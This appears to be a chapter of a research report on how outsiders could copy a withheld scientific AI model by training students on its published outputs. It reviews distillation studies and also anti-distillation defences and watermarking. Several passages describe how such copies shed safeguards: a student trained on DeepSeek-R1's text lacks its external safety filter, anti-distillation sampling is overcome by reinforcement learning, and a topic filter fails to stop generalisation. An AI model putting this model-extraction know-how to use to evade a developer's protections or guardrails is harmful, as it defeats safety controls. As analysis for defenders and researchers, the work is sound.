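A classical result called the data processing inequality limits what any copier can learn. If X is a set of data about some fact W, and Y is the result of processing X, then Y can't contain more information about W than X did:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a withheld model learned about tiles from 10,000 laboratory tests, its predictions can't contain more information about tiles than those tests and its other training data. Someone who already had all that data would seem to gain nothing from the corpus.

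That conclusion is true only with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when computing power is limited, computation can create content worth learning. Its example is AlphaZero playing chess. The rules and the training program are both short, so by classical measures the trained network contains almost no information, but in practice it contains megabytes of strategy.

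Finzi and colleagues define a quantity called epiplexity to measure this. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed amount of computing, and add each program's length to the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program with the smallest total is the best explanation available at that level of computing. Its length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing can extract. The rest of the total, the bits that encode the data, looks random to such a learner.

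They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A simple rule updates every cell according to its own state and its two neighbors', and they applied the rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first one. The three rules they used are about equally short, and running them takes the same amount of computing, but the models' results were very different:

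- With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the final row, and there was little to learn.
- With rule 30, the models made no progress, because the result looked random to them.
- With rule 54, the models kept improving as they trained, and they learned a lot of structure.

The amount of computing behind an answer is therefore a poor guide to how much a copier can learn from it. If a withheld model runs protein simulations for a month and the results follow patterns that a smaller network can learn, publishing them gives the copier much of the benefit of that computing. If the smaller network can't learn any pattern in the results, the copier can only memorize them. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but the published factors don't help much with factoring the next number.

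Unpublished measurements can make a corpus harder to learn from. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells and trained models to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. The computing needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which is consistent with trying every possible combination. The models that succeeded had to learn more than the original rule, because they also had to work out what the hidden cells could have been. A copier might have the same difficulty if a developer's predictions depended on private laboratory data.

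A copier can also change what a student learns by rearranging the corpus. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders. Games with the final position before the moves were harder to predict, but models trained on them learned more structure. These models matched those trained on the other order at chess puzzles and were much better at judging which side was ahead. A copier could similarly train a student to work back from a published result to its likely causes. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and that structure may be irrelevant to the copier's task.

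The data processing inequality still applies. If neither the developer nor the copier has measured a property of a new alloy, and none of their theories determines it, more computing won't reveal it.

### Errors in long answers

So far, each answer has been a single label, but a theory or derivation is a long sequence in which each step depends on the earlier ones. A student trained on published derivations learns only from steps that follow the teacher's own work. When it makes a mistake in its own derivation, it has to continue from a position that may be unlike anything in the corpus.

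*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case bound on the student's error. If the student's average error per step is at most ε on the teacher's sequences, its total error over L steps can grow in proportion to L²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a simple case in which the student gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A longer sequence gives the student more chances to make that mistake and leaves more steps to get wrong afterward. The expected number of wrong steps is roughly εL²/2, as long as this is small compared with L.

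Consider a student that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. On average, it would get 0.055 steps wrong in a 10-step derivation and 4.9 in a 100-step one, or about 90 times as many errors in a derivation 10 times as long. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no method can beat the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the student can question the expert during training. Wang and colleagues describe a problem with having the teacher correct the student's own attempts. When an attempt has already gone badly wrong, the text is unfamiliar to the teacher too, so the teacher's guidance is less useful.

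The worst case may be uncommon, though. Foster and colleagues show that a fixed set of sequences can be enough to avoid quadratic growth under three conditions:

1. The teacher always takes the same step from the same position.
2. The student uses one set of weights for every step, as language models do.
3. Its training uses cross-entropy loss.

The proof treats each complete sequence as one example. The finite-class bound then limits the chance that the student differs from the teacher anywhere in a sequence, so the expected number of wrong steps grows at most in proportion to the sequence's length. If only the final result counts, the bound doesn't grow with length, as long as the set of candidate students is no larger for longer sequences.

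Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Longer tasks did not make the students worse relative to the teacher. Results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut. When the teacher chooses its steps partly at random, as language models usually do, quadratic growth is again possible in the worst case, though Foster and colleagues give conditions that rule it out.

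For a scientist AI, this problem mainly affects copies of the part that writes theories and explanations. The inference machine answers each question with a single probability, and a mistake about one tile does not carry over to the next.

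## Experiments with language models trained on another model's text

Someone copying a model usually starts with a network that is already trained. For example, they can take an open language model trained on much of the internet and continue training it on the teacher's text. Experiments give some idea of how much this head start helps, which learning theory doesn't quantify.

### The imitation debate of 2023

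In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Their main training set was a fixed corpus that anyone could have collected. It contained about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on a sharing site, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens.

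Crowdworkers who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with known answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than before the training and sometimes did worse. Training them on more ChatGPT text didn't improve their results.

The students had learned mostly style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did the same 13% of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The crowdworkers often missed the factual errors in these confident answers.

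Gudibande and colleagues also tried copying one narrow ability. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, similar to those in the Natural Questions test. ChatGPT scored 31 on that test, and the table gives the students' scores.

| Training text | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Public conversations | 10 | 15 |
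| 6,000 questions written for the purpose | 22 | 27 |

Training on the purpose-written questions closed 64% of the larger student's gap to ChatGPT, while training on a much bigger set of public conversations widened it. Most of this difference arose because few of the public conversations resembled the test questions.

The paper concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous and varied set of its outputs or a better starting model. In the experiments, scores rose steadily with the size of the starting model but not with the amount of ChatGPT text used for training.

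The students also became less toxic, because they learned to decline some of the requests that ChatGPT declined. A copy can learn this kind of caution only if the teacher's text shows it. Many developers also put a separate filter around the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions on DeepSeek's own safety test without the filter and 8.5% with it. A student trained on R1's text would not get the filter, just as a copy of a scientist AI would not get the guardrail.

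### How much text a student needs

A student that starts from nothing needs a huge amount of text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students from scratch with many different teachers. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the training sets ran to as many as 512 billion tokens. From the results they derived a formula for the student's loss, meaning its average cross-entropy on real text:

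L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss on the same text, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B and the exponents are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments. The factor g grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have learned without a teacher. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

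With a large enough student and enough text, the second term shrinks to zero and the student becomes as good as its teacher. The teacher's size and training affect the student only through L_T. By this formula, a copier who knows how well the withheld model performs could plan the training without knowing how the developer built that model.

A better teacher lowers the first term of the formula, which is the teacher's own loss, but raises the second. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the teacher's loss falls from 2.5 to 2.3 and the second term rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The student's loss then improves from 2.7 to 2.6. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.1 and the second term rises to 0.6, the student's loss is back at 2.7. Busbridge and colleagues found this pattern, which researchers call the capacity gap, in experiments where the best teachers sometimes produced worse students than weaker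 teachers did. A small copy of a very capable scientist AI could have this problem, and the copier would then need a larger student to benefit from the better teacher.

The students' probabilities also moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved, even where a better teacher still produced better students. A copy of a better model can therefore be more accurate on new questions but match its teacher less closely.

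Student models trained directly on real text always caught up with distilled ones when given enough text and computing power. Distillation was more efficient only up to a certain budget, and only if the teacher had already been trained or had other uses. Someone copying a withheld model meets the second condition because the developer has already paid to train the teacher. In science, learning without a teacher often means running experiments, which cost far more than collecting web pages, so a teacher would probably remain useful for longer.

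For every token, these students received the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, an advantage that a model trained on a published corpus would lack. They still trained on large amounts of text. A student with 1.82 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, learned from about 36 billion tokens, or 3.6 million scientific papers if each has 10,000 tokens.

Copiers who start with a trained model need far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples selected from the output of its R1 model to train open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these models outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

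Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used only 1,000 training examples. They began with 59,029 questions, mostly in math, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking produce a reasoning trace and a solution for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and most of the questions that their starting model or a smaller version of it could already answer. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favoring those with long traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

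The table compares the resulting 32-billion-parameter student with others of the same size and with R1. AIME is a math competition for strong high school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
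| Student, random selection | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Student, careful selection | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Student, all the examples | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The student trained on 1,000 well-chosen examples did about as well as the one trained on all 59,000. Their scores on AIME, which has only 30 questions, differed by one question. Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0 on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their student's score from 50.0 to 56.7 by making it continue reasoning when it would have stopped early.

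DeepSeek's student did much better on AIME, but it had a different teacher and 800 times as many examples. It closed 86% of the gap between the starting model and R1 on AIME, but only 58% on GPQA Diamond, which tests science. Science questions probably depend more on knowing particular facts, which a student is less likely to learn from examples about other things.

Gudibande and colleagues' student models had learned almost nothing useful from nearly 90,000 public examples, so the number of examples can't explain why 1,000 were enough in 2025. The later student models started from much stronger models, were trained on full reasoning traces for hard problems, and were tested more on reasoning than on factual recall. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the stronger starting model matters most. Theirs had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning among the trillions of tokens in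 its original training, or pretraining. They suggest the 1,000 examples only activated an ability that was already there.

Only 53.6% of the solutions in the set of 1,000 were correct, which supports this explanation. The student can't have gained much by learning the answers, so it must have learned a way of working, such as trying several approaches and checking the results. Gudibande and colleagues had made a similar argument about facts, that a small amount of further training mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. The later results therefore overturned the 2023 paper's pessimistic conclusion about copying problem-solving but strengthened its claim that the starting model matters most.

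If an open model already knows a lot of chemistry, a few thousand published explanations might be enough to make it reason about chemistry much as the withheld model does. But if a theory appeared nowhere in its pretraining, the open model would have to learn it from the published text, and none of these experiments measures how much text that takes.

### Answers, explanations and reasoning traces

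Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, isolated the effect of including reasoning in the teacher's output. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B, has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. They gave it the same questions in both modes, producing one set of ordinary responses and another with a full reasoning trace before each response. They then trained students of five sizes on each set, using 1.3 million general-purpose questions.

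The table gives average scores on math questions that require a written answer and on general multiple-choice questions. The teacher scored 92.1 and 95.4, respectively.

| Student's parameters | Math, responses only | Math, with traces | Multiple choice, responses only | Multiple choice, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
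| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Traces helped most students a lot, especially in math. But a 14-billion-parameter student trained without traces did almost as well in math as a 3-billion-parameter student trained with them. Withholding the traces therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, because the copier can partly make up for the missing traces by using a larger student.

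Traces are also 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary responses, so training on them takes more computing. When Boizard and colleagues compared student models trained with the same amount of computing, a larger student trained on ordinary responses usually matched or beat a smaller one trained on traces. But someone training a model on a scientific corpus might have plenty of computing and few published items. In that case, the comparison at equal numbers of examples matters more, and it shows a clear advantage for traces.

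Student models trained first on ordinary responses and then on traces got most of the benefit of traces even when these made up only a quarter of the examples. A developer that published full traces for a quarter of its results, perhaps the most interesting ones, could therefore give a copier most of that benefit.

Training on traces could harm very small students. When Boizard and colleagues trained students only on math, the smallest scored 31.8 on general written questions after training on ordinary responses and 8.2 after training on traces. The damage was much smaller in larger students, and a copier interested in a single field might not care about it.

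Scientific papers are more like the ordinary responses than the reasoning traces. A paper states a result and gives an orderly argument for it, but it usually leaves out the false starts, abandoned ideas and discoveries of errors that make up a large part of a reasoning trace. A laboratory notebook would be closer to a trace.

A student model would probably learn less from bare predictions than Boizard and colleagues' students learned from ordinary responses, since a chat model's answer to a math problem often includes some of the working. If the developer of the revised scientist AI published every statement in its explanations, including those that the Predictor rated unlikely, students could also learn from the rejected ideas, most of which a short explanation written afterward would omit.

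Studies from 2026, including Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* and Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues' *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, differ on how much of a model's reasoning ability can be learned from its published summaries.

Training a student on the activity inside the teacher's network requires the teacher's weights. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 120 million parameters to match a larger teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final output. The student scored an average of 21.1 for how closely its answers overlapped with reference answers, compared with 17.7 for ordinary distillation and 23.5 for the teacher. Both the student and the teacher are versions of the 2019 model GPT-2, and larger models might benefit less.

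### A fixed corpus or a teacher on call

A student trained on fixed text sees only the teacher's work and never has its own mistakes corrected. According to learning theory, its errors can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the answer's length. Alternatively, the student can write its own answers and the teacher can grade them token by token, but this requires access to the teacher throughout training. Several studies reported that this method worked much better than training on fixed text, and some large developers adopted it.

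In October 2026, Xie, Friedman and colleagues found in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that much of this advantage came from poor tuning of the fixed-text method. They compared the two methods on four student models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each student, they trained several expert teachers in different skills and measured how much of the teachers' improvement the student recovered.

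With the largest student, training on fixed text recovered 98.2% of the improvement in a mixture of math, instruction following and database tasks, and grading the student's own attempts recovered 97.9%. In a second mixture, where all the tasks required many steps in a simulated environment, the figures were 99.0% and 99.3%. Training on fixed text took 26 GPU-hours for the first mixture and 18 for the second, while training with grading took 383 and 416. These totals exclude the compute used to generate the teacher's text, which someone using a published corpus would not need.

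The fixed-text students did this well only with a suitable learning rate, the setting that determines how much each example changes the weights, and with the teacher's failed attempts removed from the training text. Changing the learning rate alone moved the validation score by up to 11.3 points, and removing the failed attempts added about 7 percentage points to the share recovered. A copier can try different learning rates on any corpus, but removing wrong answers is harder in science, where finding out which published predictions are wrong may take an experiment.

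Xie and colleagues also reran four earlier comparisons with better tuning. The largest published advantage for grading fell from 34.3 points to 2.8. Two others fell from about 6 points to 0.5 or less, and the last fell from 6.6 to 2.8. Tuning doesn't account for all of the decrease. In the comparison with the 34.3-point gap, the original study reported a score of 28.8 for fixed text, but Xie and colleagues got 65.7 on their first attempt to reproduce it. In three of the four reruns, they also chose the settings using the same tests they reported results on.

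The main experiment by Xie and colleagues was unusually favorable to copying because the teachers and the student started from the same model. An outsider would normally start from a different model than the developer's. Xie and colleagues also tested teachers with 8 billion parameters and a student with 1.7 billion. On the many-step tasks, fixed text recovered 99.3% of the improvement, while grading recovered only 73.3%. But the fixed-text student lost 14.8 points on tasks outside its training, compared with 3.3 for the other student. Someone who wanted a copy for one field might accept that loss.

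Giving students the teacher's full probabilities for each token, along with the fixed text, made little difference. The largest student recovered 97.3% and 97.6%, slightly less than with text alone. In theory, probabilities help most where the teacher is uncertain, and a language model is probably nearly certain of most tokens in a long solution. A scientist AI's probability for an experiment nobody has done is a different kind of output, so this result is weak evidence about how much such probabilities would help a copier.

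All the methods in Xie and colleagues' main experiment used the same questions, so the results show what a student loses when the teacher can't grade its work, but not what it loses when the copier can't choose the questions. The 2023 experiment is better evidence of the effect of choosing questions. The larger student scored 27 on factual questions when the experimenters could ask ChatGPT for suitable examples, and 15 when they relied on conversations other people had posted.

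Influencing how the teacher answers may also help somewhat. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a much larger teacher write several versions of each part of a solution, then continue from the version that was most probable under the student model. The 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 34.9 on math tests after training on these solutions, compared with 29.0 after training on ordinary traces. The teacher averaged 73.9.

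Much of that gain did not require steering. A method that chose among solutions the teacher had already finished scored 33.1. A copier could do the same with a fixed corpus that contained several worked solutions to each problem, but scientific publications rarely do. Steering also depended on a warm-up in which the student learned from a few thousand of the teacher's correct solutions. Without the warm-up, steering scored 29.1, about the same as ordinary traces. With every method, the student scored far below its teacher, which suggests that the student's small size was a bigger obstacle than the lack of access.

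### Altering or marking what is published

A developer could try to publish outputs that are useful to readers but hard for a student model to learn from. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) did this with image classifiers in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*. An ordinary classifier might give one photo of a dog a 70% chance of being a dog and a 25% chance of being a wolf, and another photo a 98% chance of being a dog. A student model can learn from such differences which dogs look like wolves.

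Ye and colleagues trained their classifiers to assign nearly the same probabilities to all images of the same kind. They tested this on three standard image collections, using many distillation methods. In every case, the student model did worse than one trained on the correct labels without a teacher. The protection did not seem to harm the classifiers, which became slightly more accurate.

Training a scientific model in this way would make it much less useful. For example, a scientist AI might give one ceramic tile a 60% chance of cracking and another a 95% chance. After this training, it might give both tiles the same figure, and an engineer choosing between them would lose the information they needed. The protection might also be weaker than it was for images. Ye and colleagues compared the distilled students with students that already had the correct labels. For a new material, nobody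 outside the developer may know the correct answer, so even an answer without its uncertainty could teach a copy something new.

A developer can alter a teacher model's choice of words so that a student learns badly from its text. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the altered text did worse at first than a student trained on normal text. After further training with reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up. The handicap lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher had become so bad that there was little to learn from it.

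The teacher in this test had 1.5 billion parameters and the student 0.5 billion, and they worked only on math problems. A different way of altering the output might also stay effective for longer. But Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10% drop in performance probably too much for a commercial product, and it would be even less acceptable in a scientific record. Other researchers would design experiments around the false results, and once they knew that the developer altered its output on purpose, they would have reason to doubt all of it. Leaving out steps would do similar damage because, as Javaheri and colleagues point out, a proof with missing steps is as much of a problem for an honest researcher as for a copier.

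A less drastic option is for the developer to hide a pattern in the output it publishes and later check whether a suspected copy reproduces it. Gudibande and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had developed several ways to detect or slow copying, but that many of these were impractical because they made the model less useful.

For a scientific corpus, a pattern in the choice of words would do the least harm, since it could leave the meaning intact. To put a pattern in the numbers, the developer would have to publish figures it knows are slightly wrong. A mark in the wording would also fail to identify a student model trained on simulators built from the published theories. Even a mark that works can identify a copy only after someone has made it. That may help the developer in court, but if the copier has already released the weights, other people can keep using them.

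## Experiments that trained one scientific predictor on another's output

Many of a scientist AI's published predictions would be numbers, such as the chance that a tile cracks. Experiments in which language models learn from each other's text are only a rough guide to how well a student model could learn from such numbers. Researchers have also trained students on the output of a chess engine, protein models and simulators of atoms. In these fields, they can check the student's accuracy against game results, laboratory measurements or more fundamental calculations, as well as measure how closely it agrees with its teacher.

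### Copying a chess engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to copy Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates took about 24 years of computing time, spread over many machines. The researchers then trained new networks of three sizes on these estimates, and the networks chose moves without searching.

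The table gives each player's Elo rating in a tournament between the programs and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles it solved. It includes Leela Chess Zero, an open program that learned by playing against itself.

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
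| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's network, without search | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, with search | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The largest student was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher. By the usual Elo formula, it should score about 8.5 points in 100 games against the teacher, counting draws as half. Increasing student size from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, but roughly doubling the size again added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether still larger networks would close the gap.

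Leela's network, which was trained without a teacher, was stronger than the largest student even without search. As with KataGo in Go, knowing the rules of the game was more useful than having a very large set of answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the two programs were trained differently and Leela can also see the earlier moves of a game. Search added 440 points to Leela's rating, so someone who had copied Stockfish's evaluations and knew the rules could probably close part of the gap by adding search.

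More data helped students of every size. Networks with 7 million parameters or more began to memorize the training positions when they had labels from only 10,000 games, but not when they had labels from 100,000. The smallest student in the table solved about 84% of puzzles after training on a million games and 89% after longer training on 10 million.

The training method also mattered. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same 15 billion labels but spread each one over neighboring values, so that a student guessing 61% when Stockfish said 60% was penalized less than one guessing 90%. With this change, the largest student solved puzzles as well as AlphaZero did with search. As training methods improve, a copier could therefore train a better copy from an old corpus.

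Games against people were a poor test of the copy. On Lichess, the largest student was rated 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but 2,299 against other programs. The two ratings may not be comparable, because humans and programs rarely play each other. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and take advantage of the student's occasional blunders.

### Probabilities, bare answers and repeated questions

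Ruoss and colleagues also used the 9-million-parameter network to compare three kinds of label. One student learned the chance of winning after each move, another learned the chance of winning from each position, and the third learned only Stockfish's best move, a hard label. The table gives their ratings relative to the best-move student.

| Labels | From the same million games | With 40 million labels each |
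|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after each move | +492 | +252 |
| Chance of winning from each position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

Labeling every move worked better than labeling every position only because it produced about 30 times as many labels from the same games. With equal numbers of labels, training on probabilities still beat training on bare answers by about 250 points, enough for an expected score of about 81%. This agrees with the theoretical result that a copier can learn much more from a soft label than from a hard one.

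The mix of questions had an even larger effect. Students solved 49.9% of puzzles when they saw positions as often as they occur in real games, where the same openings recur, compared with 83.3% when each distinct position counted once. A published corpus might also contain many repeats of a few popular questions, but the repeats are easy to remove without access to the teacher.

Giving Stockfish, the teacher, ten times as long to judge each move improved its answers but didn't help this small student, which still solved about 84% of the puzzles.

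### Students that caught up with their teachers

In simulations of atoms, the gap between student and teacher has been much smaller. Chemists can calculate the forces on atoms with density functional theory (DFT), a method based on quantum physics, but it is slow. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on many DFT results, estimate the forces much faster. Gardner, Thomas du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation of atomistic foundation models across architectures and chemical domains*, used such a model to train even faster students.

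Researchers first fine-tuned a foundation model on density functional theory results for 25 arrangements of water molecules. They then used this model, the teacher, to label about 10,000 new arrangements, and trained three small student models on those labels alone. On 1,563 other arrangements, the teacher's average force error was 32 meV/Å, and the students' errors were 37, 39 and 51 meV/Å. The students' errors were up to 70% lower than those of similar networks trained directly on the original 25 arrangements. For one student, the whole process took 7.5 hours on a single GPU.

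*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this approach often gives nearly the teacher's accuracy with 10 to 100 times fewer additional DFT calculations. Much of the remaining gap may come from the students' simpler designs, which is the main reason *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) gives for its student's larger errors.

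The students in the water experiment were also more accurate than their disagreement with the teacher would suggest. When the teacher overestimated a force, the students tended to give a lower figure, which was closer to the truth. Gardner and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that a small network can't reproduce a teacher's erratic errors and smooths them out.

This experiment needed query access to the teacher, which helped create the new arrangements as well as label them, at an average of about five calls per arrangement. Someone with a fixed corpus would need it to contain enough examples of the right liquid already.

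Protein researchers have run an experiment closer to training on a fixed corpus. In *Expert-guided protein Language Models enable accurate and blazingly fast fitness prediction*, Marquet, Schlensok and colleagues (2024) trained a student model, VespaG, on the output of GEMME. GEMME predicts how much a mutation will harm a protein by comparing the protein with its relatives in other species. The training labels were 39 million mutation scores for about 5,000 human proteins.

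VespaG has only 660,000 parameters, but its input comes from ESM-2, an open protein language model with 3 billion. ESM-2 had already learned from a large collection of natural protein sequences, and its weights stayed fixed while VespaG learned to turn ESM-2's output into mutation scores.

On ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements, VespaG's predictions had an average rank correlation with the measurements of 0.480, about the same as GEMME's. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions and measurements were in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. On a subset of 66 sets, VespaG's correlation was only 0.021 lower than AlphaMissense's.

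Most of this ability may have come from ESM-2. On the 189 sets that didn't involve viruses, VespaG scored 0.491, while ESM-2 used in the standard way, without GEMME's labels, scored about 0.455. The labels helped more on the 28 virus sets, where ESM-2 is weak. They added 0.140 there, but VespaG still scored 0.048 below GEMME.

VespaG also scored 0.404 on 146 computer-designed proteins. GEMME usually produced no predictions for these proteins because they have too few natural relatives, and ESM-2 alone scored 0.034, hardly better than chance. A copy that combines a published corpus with other knowledge might therefore make predictions that the original can't.

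Dinh, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how many labels a student needs if it starts from a closely related model, in *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model*. Their teacher was a pool of 11 open protein models from the ESM family. For each mutation, they took the lowest score from any model, which was the strongest prediction that the mutation was harmful. They then trained individual members of the family on these pooled scores.

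The students were tested on ClinVar, a public database of mutations classified as harmful or harmless. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random harmful mutation as more harmful than a random harmless one. The smallest student, with 8 million parameters, improved from 65% to nearly 88%. A student with 35 million parameters reached 86.9% after training on about 200 proteins and 89.6% with the full set of 18,683. Three of the larger students became more accurate than the pooled teacher.

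Two hundred proteins still provide about 1.9 million scores to train on, if each protein has about 500 amino acids and each amino acid could change into any of 19 others. But the student needed examples from only a small part of the subject. Similarly, when VespaG's developers retrained it on about 2,000 proteins from one species of bacterium, it still worked about as well on proteins from other kinds of organism.

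### Copying one output of a larger system

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acids, gives a confidence score for each part of the shape. In *AlphaFold distillation for inverse protein design*, Melnyk, Lozano and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AFDistill to predict these scores directly from the amino acids. They used scores from AlphaFold's public database because the probabilities behind the scores were harder to collect or unavailable. AFDistill started from ProtBert, a protein language model with 420 million parameters.

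High scores are much more common than low ones in the database, so Melnyk and colleagues built sets of examples with a more even mix of scores. They divided the range of scores into 50 bins and measured the student's cross-entropy loss on examples held back from training.

| Training examples | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 million, original mix | 3.24 |
| 1 million, balanced | 2.63 |
| 10 million, balanced | 2.43 |
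| More than 60 million, balanced | 2.40 |

A student that spread its guess evenly over 14 of the 50 bins, always including the right one, would have a loss of about 2.63, compared with about 2.40 for 11 bins. More than 60 times as many examples therefore reduced the student's uncertainty only slightly. Balancing the examples seems to have helped more, although losses on sets with different mixes of examples are only roughly comparable.

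Scores from the final student, AFDistill, had a correlation of 0.76 with AlphaFold's, so a large corpus did not produce a close copy even of this one output. One reason may be that AlphaFold also looks up related proteins before making a prediction, while AFDistill is given only the protein being scored, and more examples can't fully make up for missing inputs. AFDistill also doesn't predict the protein's shape, which is AlphaFold's main purpose.

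Airas and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation of a Protein Language Model*, seem to have come much closer with far fewer examples. Their teacher, the open version of the protein model ESM3, has 1.4 billion parameters and gave the probabilities of eight local shapes, such as a helix or a flat sheet, for every amino acid in 19,200 proteins. The student was a new network with 45,000 parameters. On the proteins used for training, the student gave the correct shape an average probability of 87.0%, compared with 89.2% for ESM3. On new proteins, all larger than any it had trained on, the student averaged 85.2%.

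But the student had an easier task than ESM3, which had to infer the local shapes from the amino acids alone. The student also received the positions of the protein's backbone atoms. A standard program can work out local shapes from atomic positions, and Airas and Zhang used that program's answers as a second set of training labels. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the student learned to do what ESM3 does.

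The researchers wanted a fast way to approximate the effect of water on a protein without simulating every water molecule. They turned the student's probabilities into an energy and used it to simulate eight proteins. All eight stayed close to their folded shapes, while three of them strayed further under a standard approximation. Some of this stability came from the energy formula, which favored the local shapes in each protein's known structure. Still, someone copying a withheld model may want only one useful part of it, and a very small network may be enough for that.

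### Questions outside the training set

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a student model with 270 million parameters on Stockfish's best chess moves. They first removed every position that could arise only after a pawn had been promoted, such as any in which White had three queens. This filter, which resembles a guardrail that removes a topic from a corpus, excluded only about 0.4% of the positions.

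| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% | 79% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% | 87% |
| Puzzles of the removed kind | 99.6% | 68% | 85% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97% | 30% | 40% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90% | 2% | 4% |

The student nearly always made legal moves, even on boards unlike any in its training, but in game positions with extra pieces it agreed with Stockfish about half as often as in ordinary ones. It did almost as well on the kind of puzzle removed from its training as on other puzzles. Most puzzles have a single good move, and the student could usually find it with what it had learned from the rest of its training.

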